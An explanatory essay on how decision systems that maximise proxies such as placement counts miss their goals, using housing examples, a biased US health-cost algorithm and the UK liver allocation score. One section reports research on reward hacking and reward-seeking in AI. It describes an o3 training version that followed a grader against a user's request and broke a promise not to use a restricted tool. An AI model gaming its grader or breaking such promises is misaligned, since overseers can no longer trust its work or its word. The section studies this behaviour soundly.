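# How decision systems that maximise a proxy, such as the number of placements, miss the intended outcome

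## What decision systems are told to maximise and what they are for

Public agencies and companies use software to decide which town receives a refugee family, which foster home takes a child, which vacancy a jobseeker hears about and which video comes up next on a phone. The software makes these choices to maximise a number. That number is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome, which is what the people responsible for the system want it to achieve. Agencies and companies have good reasons to use proxies, since the intended outcome may take years to show or may leave no record. But a system can increase the proxy while the intended outcome stays the same or gets worse. Economists, psychologists and management scholars described this failure long before computer scientists did, and the fields still do not agree on what to call it.

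Imagine a housing office that finds homes for families who have lost theirs. New cases arrive every day, and there are never enough homes. A placement is one assignment of a person or family to a home, job, location or service. On Friday the managers receive a report with the week's placement volume at the top, which is the number of placements made, whether or not they last. Suppose a family moves out after a month because the flat is two hours from the father's job. This kind of breakdown is called a disruption. The family goes back into the queue, and when the office houses them again, the placement volume rises by one.

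The managers know that the figure leaves something out. They want the homes to suit the families, and they want the families to stay. Fit is how well a placement suits the needs and abilities of everyone it joins, the landlord included. Stability is how long a placement lasts without breaking down. (Economists who study matching use "stable" differently, for an assignment in which no two parties would both rather have each other than the partners they got. An assignment can pass that test and still fall apart by spring.)

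### Predict, score, assign

A typical system for an office like this works in three steps.

1. Predict. A statistical model learns from the records of past placements. For every family i and every home j it estimates p(i, j), the probability of some recorded outcome if that family went to that home.
2. Score. The system converts each prediction into a score s(i, j). The score may simply be the probability, or the office may add points for a long wait and take some off for a costly move.
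3. Assign. An optimisation program picks the combination of placements with the highest total score that the available homes allow.

Let x(i, j) equal 1 if family i goes to home j, and 0 if not. The program maximises the sum of s(i, j) · x(i, j) over all pairs. The x(i, j) can add up to at most 1 for each family, so no family gets two homes, and to at most c(j) for each home, where c(j) is the number of families that home j can take. The calculation covers all the families at once because dealing with them one at a time wastes scarce places. For example, a family that would do well anywhere might take the only ground-floor flat just before a family with a wheelchair user is considered.

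The assignment step returns the best total for whatever scores it receives. If the result is disappointing, the cause is usually an earlier choice of which outcome to predict and how to score it. Invented figures for two families and two homes with one place each show how much the result depends on that choice.

| Possible placement | Chance of moving in this week | Chance of still living there after a year |
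|---|---|---|
| Family A, North Street | 90% | 40% |
| Family A, South Street | 60% | 70% |
| Family B, North Street | 70% | 60% |
| Family B, South Street | 80% | 30% |

This example assumes that a family that does not move in this week will do so next week. If A goes to North Street and B to South Street, the office can expect 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 moves this week, but only 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 families still in place after a year. If A goes to South Street and B to North Street, both totals are 1.3. A system that scores placements by the chance of a quick move will send A to North Street. This raises the expected number of moves in Friday's report but roughly halves the expected number of lasting homes.

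If the program scored one point per placement, both arrangements would get two points, and it would return whichever it reached first. Counting placements therefore takes no account of fit. Rewarding speed works against fit in this table because the quick homes are the ones that families leave. In an office where families stayed in the quick homes, a system that maximised speed would do no harm.

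### Goodhart, Campbell, Kerr and the AI researchers

The best-known version of the problem is Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to fail once someone uses it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled how the law arose. Around 1970, he and colleagues at the Bank found that they could predict the public's demand for money fairly well from a simple equation that included interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for replacing its direct limits on lending with control through interest rates, which it did in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, lending and broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the reform itself, which made banks compete so hard for deposits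 that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed.

The equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, continued to hold. Goodhart saw the same pattern abroad, where the equation for the central bank's preferred indicator almost always failed worst. He wrote this up as what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975.

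Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That claim is much stronger than the episode supports. Goodhart had observed a pattern over a few turbulent years, and critics of the Bank had a rival explanation, that monetary policy had been too loose. His account also doesn't require anyone to have deliberately distorted the figures. The old relationship had held only under the old rules, and it broke down when banks and borrowers responded to new ones.

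Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who had been making a similar argument about social programmes since 1969, added the problem of deliberate distortion. He argued that the more a government relies on a number for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the work it is meant to track. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a force solves. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the rate. Another was an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed, so they concentrated on the easiest cases. This is called creaming, which means choosing the people most likely to score well on the measure, whether or not they gain most. Campbell took these cases seriously but admitted that his evidence was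 mostly anecdotal.

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published an essay on the folly of rewarding one thing, A, while hoping for another, B. In a reply, *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) argued that modern organisations, including some that Kerr had criticised, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. For example, if families are sleeping in cars, a housing office may deliberately reward fast placements while hoping for suitable ones. Its managers have then accepted a gap between the proxy and the goal, but they can forget that they did. Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for managers' tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal, and have found it in experiments even where nobody's pay depended on the measure.

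AI researchers came to the problem through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate what might go wrong. It distinguished two ways an objective can be wrong: "negative side effects", where the robot disturbs its surroundings while working, and "reward hacking", where it games its reward function. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) kept this distinction in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test worlds for learning programs. Each world has a performance function that the program never sees, which the researchers use to check whether the program behaved as intended. A housing office seldom has such a function to compute, which makes the same check harder.

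In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many later papers cite this definition. The group had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. When a system learns from rewards, as this one did, specification gaming is usually called reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, since a poor one might never have found the trick.

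### Neglect, loopholes and reward-seeking

At least three different failures go by these names, and they call for different remedies.

Neglect is the simplest of them. The system fails to account for something people care about because its objective has no term for it. For example, the housing program might send a family across the city from the children's school because the score doesn't include distance to school. The system isn't exploiting a loophole, and anyone who read the scoring rule beforehand could have foreseen the result.

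A system exploits a loophole when it reaches a high score in a way that its designers did not foresee and would have ruled out. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went in circles hitting the same blocks. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such cases by whether the loophole is in the reward or the environment. Designers have to change what they reward in the first case, and fix bugs or spell out limits they had taken for granted in the second. The housing office would create a loophole if it let the software set the length of each stay. The software could then split one six-month placement into six one-month placements, which would multiply the number of placements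 by six without housing any more people.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking when it represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Language models can learn to represent a grader because much of their training consists of producing answers for one, an automated process that scores them. In an example from the paper, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from late in a training run, for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

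Anecdotes like that one are poor measurements. Ordinary behaviour is no better, because a model that follows its users' preferences and one that follows its grader's act alike whenever the grader rewards what the users want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of the model on synthetic articles and textbooks to give them opposite beliefs. They taught the first copy that the grader favours a certain style of code and that the users or developers favour the opposite style, and they taught the second copy the reverse. The measure is how often the first copy writes in that style minus how often the second does. It is positive if the model follows the grader's preference, negative if it follows the users' or developers', and near zero if neither preference affects it. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the o3 run.

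The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test with more at stake, in which the model promises a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool but cannot finish the task without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. All these versions came from a run without safety training, so the rates do not describe a publicly available product. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since the early version broke fewer promises than before under both beliefs. The useful measure is therefore the gap between the two conditions, which grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one.

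Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking and reward hacking do not imply each other. A model may skip difficult software tests out of a narrow habit, without considering how it will be graded. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it predicts that good behaviour will earn the reward. The housing office's assignment program cannot be a reward-seeker because it has no representation of the managers or their report. The caseworkers have one, and a language model that drafts placements for them might too.

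### Whether neglect counts as gaming

Papers disagree on whether neglect should go by the same name as the flipped block. The papers of 2016 and 2017 listed side effects separately from reward hacking, which suggests that it should not. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) takes a similar view. It describes the agent as "exploiting" the specification, and it credits earlier formal work with separating reward hacking from ordinary misspecification. Other papers divide the terms differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates reward hacking with what models learn in training and studies specification gaming as something they do once in use. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats the two terms as synonyms, but then lists specification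 gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking, alongside "proxy optimization".

The argument for including neglect is that the 2020 definition requires only that a system meet the letter of its objective and miss the intended outcome. A program that fills every home and ignores fit does both. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which gives the formal treatment, also counts overlooked side effects among the dangers of optimising a proxy. But after giving the 2020 definition, Krakovna and colleagues describe the behaviour as exploiting a loophole, and nearly all their examples involve one. They also concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, from the flipped block to a brilliant move in the board game Go, and that there is no objective way to tell the bad ones from the good.

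Neglect fits the definition of gaming, but the word is misleading because it sends people to look for misconduct by the machine. Whoever wrote the objective has to fix neglect by adding the missing goal, which means finding some way to measure it. Loopholes need closing one after another, and a stronger optimiser will find more of them. Reward-seeking may survive even a better scoring rule, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns the same reward as one that shares the developers' aims.

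Most failures of placement systems are cases of neglect. A program that can only choose pairs from a list, within fixed capacities, has few loopholes to exploit. It may favour pairs whose predicted scores are too high, but it cannot redefine a placement or alter a record. Staff can do both, for instance by recording a two-night stay as a placement, and Campbell's warning is about them. Even with honest staff, accurate records and perfect predictions for every pair, a system that rewards quick moves would still send family A to North Street.

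## Why the intended outcome is seldom what gets measured

The housing office could instead score each placement by the chance that the family will still be there after a year. The invented table gave that chance for every family and home, but a real office would have to estimate it from its own records, which lack much of the information it needs.

### Waiting for the result

The office can count quick moves every Friday, but it has to wait a year to learn whether a family stayed that long. If it wants to train its model on two years of placements, each followed for a year, it has to wait three years. By then the oldest placements are three years old. If rents have risen or a bus route has closed in the meantime, the model may be wrong about today's families, a problem that statisticians call distribution shift.

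Measuring too early also causes errors. Suppose the office placed ten families six months ago. One left after a month, another left after three months, and eight are still there. The stays that have ended lasted two months on average, which makes the homes look bad because the average leaves out the eight families that stayed. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that handles unfinished stays, counts those eight as having stayed at least six months. It still can't show what will happen in the seventh month. Some researchers fill that gap with a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome, but they need older long-term data to establish the link.

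An early measurement can even make a helpful programme look harmful. *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) discusses job programmes that encourage people to go back to school. Participants may work and earn less while they study, then earn more for years afterwards. A measurement taken after three months would record the programme as a failure.

### The homes nobody tried

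A family lives in one home at a time, so the office never learns how the family would have fared in another. Researchers call such data selective labels, because the outcomes exist only for the assignments someone made.

Suppose the office has homes in the city centre and on the edge, where there are few buses, so the caseworkers have sent every family with a car to the edge and every family without one to the centre. The table gives the true share of families that would still be in place after a year.

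| | Centre | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a car | 80% (never tried) | 80% (on record) |
| Families without a car | 60% (on record) | 20% (never tried) |

In the records, 80% of stays at the edge last a year, against 60% in the centre. If nobody recorded which families had cars, a model trained on these records will predict an 80% chance of staying a year for any family sent to the edge. Recording car ownership does not solve the problem, because every family with a car went to the edge. The records are equally consistent with cars helping families to stay and with edge homes helping them to stay.

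Suppose there are 100 families of each kind. The caseworkers' arrangement gives 80 + 60 = 140 lasting homes, the most possible. If the edge has room for everybody, the model will recommend sending all 200 families there, predicting 160 lasting homes. The actual number would be 80 + 20 = 100. Testing the model on records held back from training would not reveal the mistake, because those records come from the same two cells of the table. The office can fill in the other two cells only if some families go where the caseworkers would not normally have sent them, perhaps because the usual district was full that week.

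In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a medical model that made a similar mistake. It rated pneumonia patients who also had asthma as less likely than others to develop complications. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals sent those patients to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Someone noticed the problem before any hospital used the model. If doctors had relied on it to decide who needed intensive care, they would have withheld the treatment that produced the good results.

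### People who would have managed anyway

Even a complete and timely record of outcomes does not show how much the service contributed to them. The impact of a placement or programme is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it.

A job centre might have 100 places on a support scheme and 200 people who qualify. Half of them lost their jobs recently, and 80% of this group would find work without help and 85% with it. The other half have been out of work for years, and help would raise their chances from 20% to 45%. The centre can report that 85% of participants found work if it gives all the places to the recently unemployed, but only 45% if it gives them to the long-term unemployed. Yet the first choice leaves 85 + 20 = 105 of the 200 people in work, and the second leaves 80 + 45 = 125.

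The reported rate is misleading because it covers only the people who got places. If the centre counted all 200, the total would include the 100 people who would have found work unaided, whichever group it helped. The choice with the higher total would then also have the larger impact. This assumes that helping one person into a job doesn't take that job from someone else, an assumption that Heckman and colleagues also make to keep their model simple.

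Heckman and colleagues model each person as having two possible earnings figures at every age a, counted in years since the training: Y1(a) with the programme and Y0(a) without it. The impact at that age is Y1(a) − Y0(a). The programme's value for one person is the sum of these impacts over the rest of that person's life, each divided by (1 + r)^a, where r is the interest rate, minus the programme's cost. No one can observe both Y1 and Y0 for the same person, so evaluators have to estimate impact by comparing groups. Heckman and colleagues report that every performance system they knew of used short-term outcomes instead, which were only loosely related to long-term impact in evaluations of US job training.

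This gap gives centres an incentive to cream, which means picking the people with the best prospects. Creaming would do no harm if those people also gained the most from training, because the centre would then maximise impact without aiming to. Managers cannot rely on their staff to identify who will gain, because staff predicted this poorly in two studies that Heckman and colleagues cite, one of a US training programme for welfare recipients and one of Swiss caseworkers.

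### Whose idea of fit

The housing office has to decide what fit is before it can measure it. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a measure captures the intended concept. Length of stay has some validity as a measure of fit, since people tend to leave homes that do not suit them. But a family may stay in a damp flat because it can't afford to move, or leave a good one because the mother has found a better job in another city.

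The people involved may also want different things. Suppose a family rates flat 1 at nine out of ten, because it is next to the school, and flat 2 at six. The landlord, who owns both, rates the family at four as tenants of flat 1, which has thin walls and elderly neighbours, and at eight as tenants of flat 2. The office could combine the ratings into one fit score by giving the family's rating a weight w and the landlord's a weight 1 − w. Flat 1 then scores 4 + 5w and flat 2 scores 8 − 2w, so flat 1 scores higher if w is above 4/7 (about 0.57) and flat 2 if it is below. The office could not determine w from more data on past tenancies, because w expresses how much each party's wishes ought to count.

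Official mandates often set several goals without saying how to weigh them. According to its *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates donated organs in the UK, is directed to secure the most effective use of organs, patients' safety and survival, and equity. Any formula that ranks patients has to trade these goals off against each other.

Narayanan and colleagues use "target-construct mismatch" for the gap between what a model predicts and what its owners want it to predict, and they argue that some gap almost always exists. They also think public discussion focuses too much on a model's inputs. Agencies publish the list of inputs, such as age or blood test results, and critics ask them to remove the sensitive ones. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness, and that removing sensitive inputs is usually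 ineffective.

### Medical cost as a stand-in for illness

A proxy can track the goal well on average but much less well for one group than for another. Suppose the housing office treats complaints as a sign of poor fit. It has housed 100 long-settled families and 100 newly arrived ones, and 30 in each group are unhappy. If 60% of the unhappy settled families complain, the office receives 18 complaints from them. If only 20% of the unhappy newcomers complain, because they don't speak the language or fear losing the flat, it receives six. The office would conclude that newcomers are a third as likely to be badly housed, and direct its help to the settled families.

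Something similar happened in American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra attention, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. To find these patients, many used a commercial algorithm that predicted each person's medical costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, so they could check the scores against costs and health separately.

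The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, passed the first check, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Their scores were the same because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in spending mainly to unequal access to care and unequal treatment.

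To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a programme that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. A count of conditions can miss illness, because doctors can only diagnose people who see them. The researchers therefore also looked at test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and again found worse health among Black patients than among white patients with the same score.

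The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. This shows that a different target would help, but not which patients hospitals enrolled afterwards. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, to stop using it or show that it did not discriminate. Optum replied that the model was very good at predicting cost, which was its purpose. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients' care. From May 2025 the rule required providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk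 of such discrimination.

### Five years of life after a transplant

In the UK, the score that ranks patients for a donated liver includes only the first five years of survival, which affects young patients most. NHS Blood and Transplant counted 781 people on the liver transplant list on 31 March 2025. About 70% of those who join the list for a planned, liver-only transplant receive one within two years.

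Allen, Taylor and colleagues' *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that, until 2018, each transplant centre received offers of livers from its own part of the country and ranked its patients by need. A national ranking then replaced this system for most livers from donors whose brains had died. Regional arrangements continue for livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the expected results of the change as more years of life gained from the livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

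When a liver becomes available, a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each compatible patient and offers the liver to the one with the highest score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant from that donor, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Each estimate counts only the days of life within those five years, so neither can exceed about 1,826 days. The developers chose five years because their data covered no longer period. In 2015 a patient group formally objected that the cap would understate the benefit to younger people, who stand to gain more years.

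Researchers later estimated the size of the effect from the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, using synthetic data for the parts of the score that the records did not cover. Older and younger patients were equally ill on the standard scales of liver disease, but their scores differed greatly.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
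| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

A patient who would live 861 days without a transplant can score at most 1,826 − 861 = 965, even if the operation were certain to succeed. This is well below the older group's median score. If a new liver gave a 30-year-old another 30 years, the score would count only the first five.

The cap also makes predicted survival with a transplant similar for most groups, at about four and a half years, because about 85% of patients live at least five years after a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues point out that this prediction therefore hardly affects the ranking, which depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant. They find this ironic, because the main argument for the new score was that it would take survival after the transplant into account.

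A score that mostly measures urgency may still prevent deaths on the waiting list, and early results suggest that this one did. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the list fell in the first two years, while survival after a transplant got no worse. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, 3% of patients in the first 27 months died or became too ill for a transplant within three months of joining the list, compared with 5% in the 27 months before. The death rate fell in every age group, including among younger patients.

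The longer record is less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which runs to September 2025, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list ranged from 6% to 12% across the yearly groups, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The later groups include patients who joined during the pandemic, which disrupted transplants. The early fall is also hard to credit to the score alone, because sharing moved from regional to national at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that both national sharing and a better measure of need may have helped. The review finds no significant change in survival 90 days or one year after a transplant, but these figures can't show whether the scheme has increased the years gained over a lifetime.

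The predictions of survival without a transplant had a separate fault. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) reported that adding liver cancer to simulated patients lowered their chance of an offer. The model predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer on the list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happened because the developers fitted separate models to the two groups, and the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. For most of the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

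In 2023 the *Financial Times* quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who argued that no one under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant disputed a version of this claim about people under 40. It replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver as the highest-ranked patient in the country, and another 285 had by other routes. These numbers show that young adults can score highly, but not whether they wait longer than equally ill older people. TechInformed, a trade news site, relayed a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. That average does not account for how ill the patients were, so the Edinburgh comparison is better evidence on this point, although it models offers instead of observing them.

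Whether the longer wait is a fault depends on which of the scheme's two aims comes first. If it is to prevent deaths on the list, it makes sense to give livers to the people who would die soonest, and at the same level of illness these are more often older people. If it is to gain the most years of life, the scheme would have to count years beyond the fifth.

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response to the official five-year review of the scheme, seven patient organisations asked for a third consideration, quality of life, to count towards a patient's priority. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood. One patient, who was 27 at transplant, described having made a suicide plan after a couple of years on the list, but survival figures would still record those years as a success.

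The review accepted much of the critics' case. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement on a draft from September 2025, it recommended that the revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a needs-based score that would include quality of life, and an appeals process for patients. In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead putting it into practice. Rowe had publicly criticised the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023), written with Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues. The redesign will need to measure quality of life on the waiting list, but the review and PSC Support agree that validated tools for this are lacking.

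## How maximising a proxy pulls a system away from its goal

A proxy can differ from the goal without doing harm as long as nobody acts on it. Any harm begins when staff or software choose the option that raises the proxy most. How much of the intended outcome they lose depends on how the proxy and the goal are related across the available options, and in many cases they lose nothing.

### Quick and careful work in a 120-hour week

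Suppose the housing office's staff have 120 hours a week for finding homes. A quick placement takes two hours and has a 50% chance of lasting. A careful placement, in which a caseworker visits the flat and phones the school, takes three hours and has an 80% chance of lasting.

| | Quick | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Placements a week | 60 | 40 |
| Placements that last | 30 | 32 |
| Placements that break down | 30 | 8 |
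| Placements per settled family | 2 | 1.25 |
| Staff hours per settled family | 4 | 3.75 |

An office that maximises placement volume will work quickly, making 50% more placements than a careful office but settling two fewer families a week.

Each new placement of a returning family is counted again, so if every attempt has the same probability p of lasting, each family adds an average of 1/p placements to the total, which is 2 for quick work and 1.25 for careful work. Suppose 30 new families arrive each week. Either method can settle them all, but quick work takes 60 placements and careful work takes 37.5. The quick office therefore reports 60% more placements for settling the same number of families, and its families move more often. If 32 families arrive each week, careful work can just keep up, but with quick work the queue grows by two families a week, or about 100 in a year.

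A slightly better success rate for quick work would close the gap between 30 and 32 families. At a success rate of p, quick work settles 60p families a week, so it beats careful work once p passes 32/60, or about 0.533. Above that rate, maximising volume does no harm in this example. An office that doesn't record breakdowns can't tell whether its own rate is above or below that threshold.

The success rate that quick work needs to match careful work also changes if breakdowns take up staff time. If each breakdown takes an extra hour, quick work yields 48 placements a week, of which 24 last, and careful work yields 37.5, of which 30 last. Quick work would then need a success rate above 0.6 to produce more lasting placements than careful work.

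### Picking the highest score

Software that ranks homes has a different problem, even when its score leaves nothing out. Suppose the office scores 100 possible homes for one family. Their true suitability, G, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is M = G + E, where E is random error, independent of G and with the same standard deviation.

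The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. Scores are more spread out than suitability, with a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Because G and E vary equally, half of any score is error on average, and the top-scoring home has an expected suitability of 1.77. If the office could have seen G directly, the home it chose would have had an average suitability of 2.51.

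More generally, a home with score m has expected suitability m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)), where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is always positive, so with this kind of error a higher score always means higher expected suitability. The chosen home is far better than one picked at random, which would have an expected suitability of 0. But managers who treat 3.55 as a forecast of its suitability will be disappointed, because its expected suitability is lower. The ranking becomes less accurate if some scores are less reliable than others, because the homes with the largest errors are overrepresented at the top of the list.

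### Leaving out part of the goal

Now suppose the score has no error but omits something. Let the value of a placement be V = S + F, where S is speed and F is fit. Measure both on a scale where speed has a standard deviation of 1, and let fit have k times that spread. Let r be the correlation between them across the available homes. If the two are jointly normal, a home that is s units faster than average has an expected fit of rks, so its expected value is

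s + rks = (1 + rk)s.

Each extra unit of speed therefore changes expected value by 1 + rk. The table shows the results when fit varies twice as much as speed (k = 2) and the office picks the fastest of 100 homes.

| Correlation r | Change in value per unit of speed | Expected value of the fastest home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.6 | 4.0 |
| 0 | +1.0 | 2.5 |
| −0.3 | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

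At r = −0.3 the fastest homes fit worse than average, but the gain in speed outweighs the loss of fit. At r = −0.6 the office would do better to choose a home at random. Selecting for speed does harm only when rk is below −1. Since r cannot go below −1, k must be greater than 1 for this to happen, which means the omitted goal must vary more than the measured one, so an office whose homes all suit families about equally well can safely choose the quickest.

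A theorem by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, covers both of these cases. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error, which may be correlated with the goal. If the goal and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, then among options that score above a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

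The fraction is 1/2 when the error is independent of the goal and has the same variance, as in the first example. If the proxy is speed and the goal is speed plus fit, the error is −F and the fraction is 1 + rk. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the goal keeps rising with the proxy. In the housing example, their condition amounts to rk > −0.5, which is stricter than necessary because the fraction is positive whenever rk > −1.

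They call this outcome benign, although the correlation between proxy and goal fades towards zero among the highest-scoring options. The score no longer helps much in choosing between the top-scoring homes, but those homes still tend to be good.

### Rare but enormous errors

These results depend on the normal distribution, under which very large errors are extremely rare. They are more common in records kept by people. Suppose one score in a thousand contains a typing error that adds anything up to several thousand points, regardless of what the home is like. With 100 homes, there is a 10% chance that the list contains such an error, and the expected suitability of the top home falls from 1.77 to about 1.60. With 10,000 homes, the list almost certainly contains several, and a home with one of these errors comes top. Its expected suitability is about zero, compared with 2.72 for the top home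 if there were no typing errors. Searching the longer list therefore makes the result worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of maximising a measure depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability falls as errors get larger. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. They call the law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

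Majka and El-Mhamdi add that how the error relates to the goal matters as well as the error's tail. In their strong case, the goal is never negative and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Selecting for a high score then means selecting for a large error and therefore a poor result. With one choice of settings, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. In this example, unlike in the earlier work, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. To judge the danger, a manager therefore needs to know what kind of homes have the errors as well as how large the errors are.

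### Effort moves to what is measured

Caseworkers respond to how they are measured. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can reward only what it can measure.

In one model of incentive pay, a builder renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The model assumes that the builder finds an hour's work equally burdensome on the measured and unmeasured parts of the job, and will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. It also assumes that the job is worthless to the owner if the builder neglects the unmeasured part. If the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, the builder gains by shifting all effort to finishing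 on time, which makes the job worthless. Under a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favour either part and will follow the owner's instructions. The best contract in the model therefore has no bonus, even for a builder who does not mind risk.

That result is stark because its assumptions are. A more general version of the model allows the worker to put some effort into both tasks without a bonus for either. The best bonus for the measured task then has the same sign as

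B1 − B2 · C12/C22.

Here B1 is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B2 is the same for the unmeasured task. C12 and C22 describe how the worker's costs rise, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If B1 = 1, B2 = 2 and the ratio is 0.6, the result is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, the same as for speed and fit at r = −0.6, and the employer would lose by encouraging the measured task. If each extra unit of measured effort instead adds 0.3 units of unmeasured effort, the result is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the bonus should be larger than if the tasks were unrelated.

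When a housing office gives caseworkers a bonus for placing families quickly, the effect on how well the homes suit the families depends on how caseworkers speed up their work. A caseworker who stops visiting flats places families sooner, but in less suitable homes. Phoning families the day they apply may improve both speed and fit, because more homes are still free.

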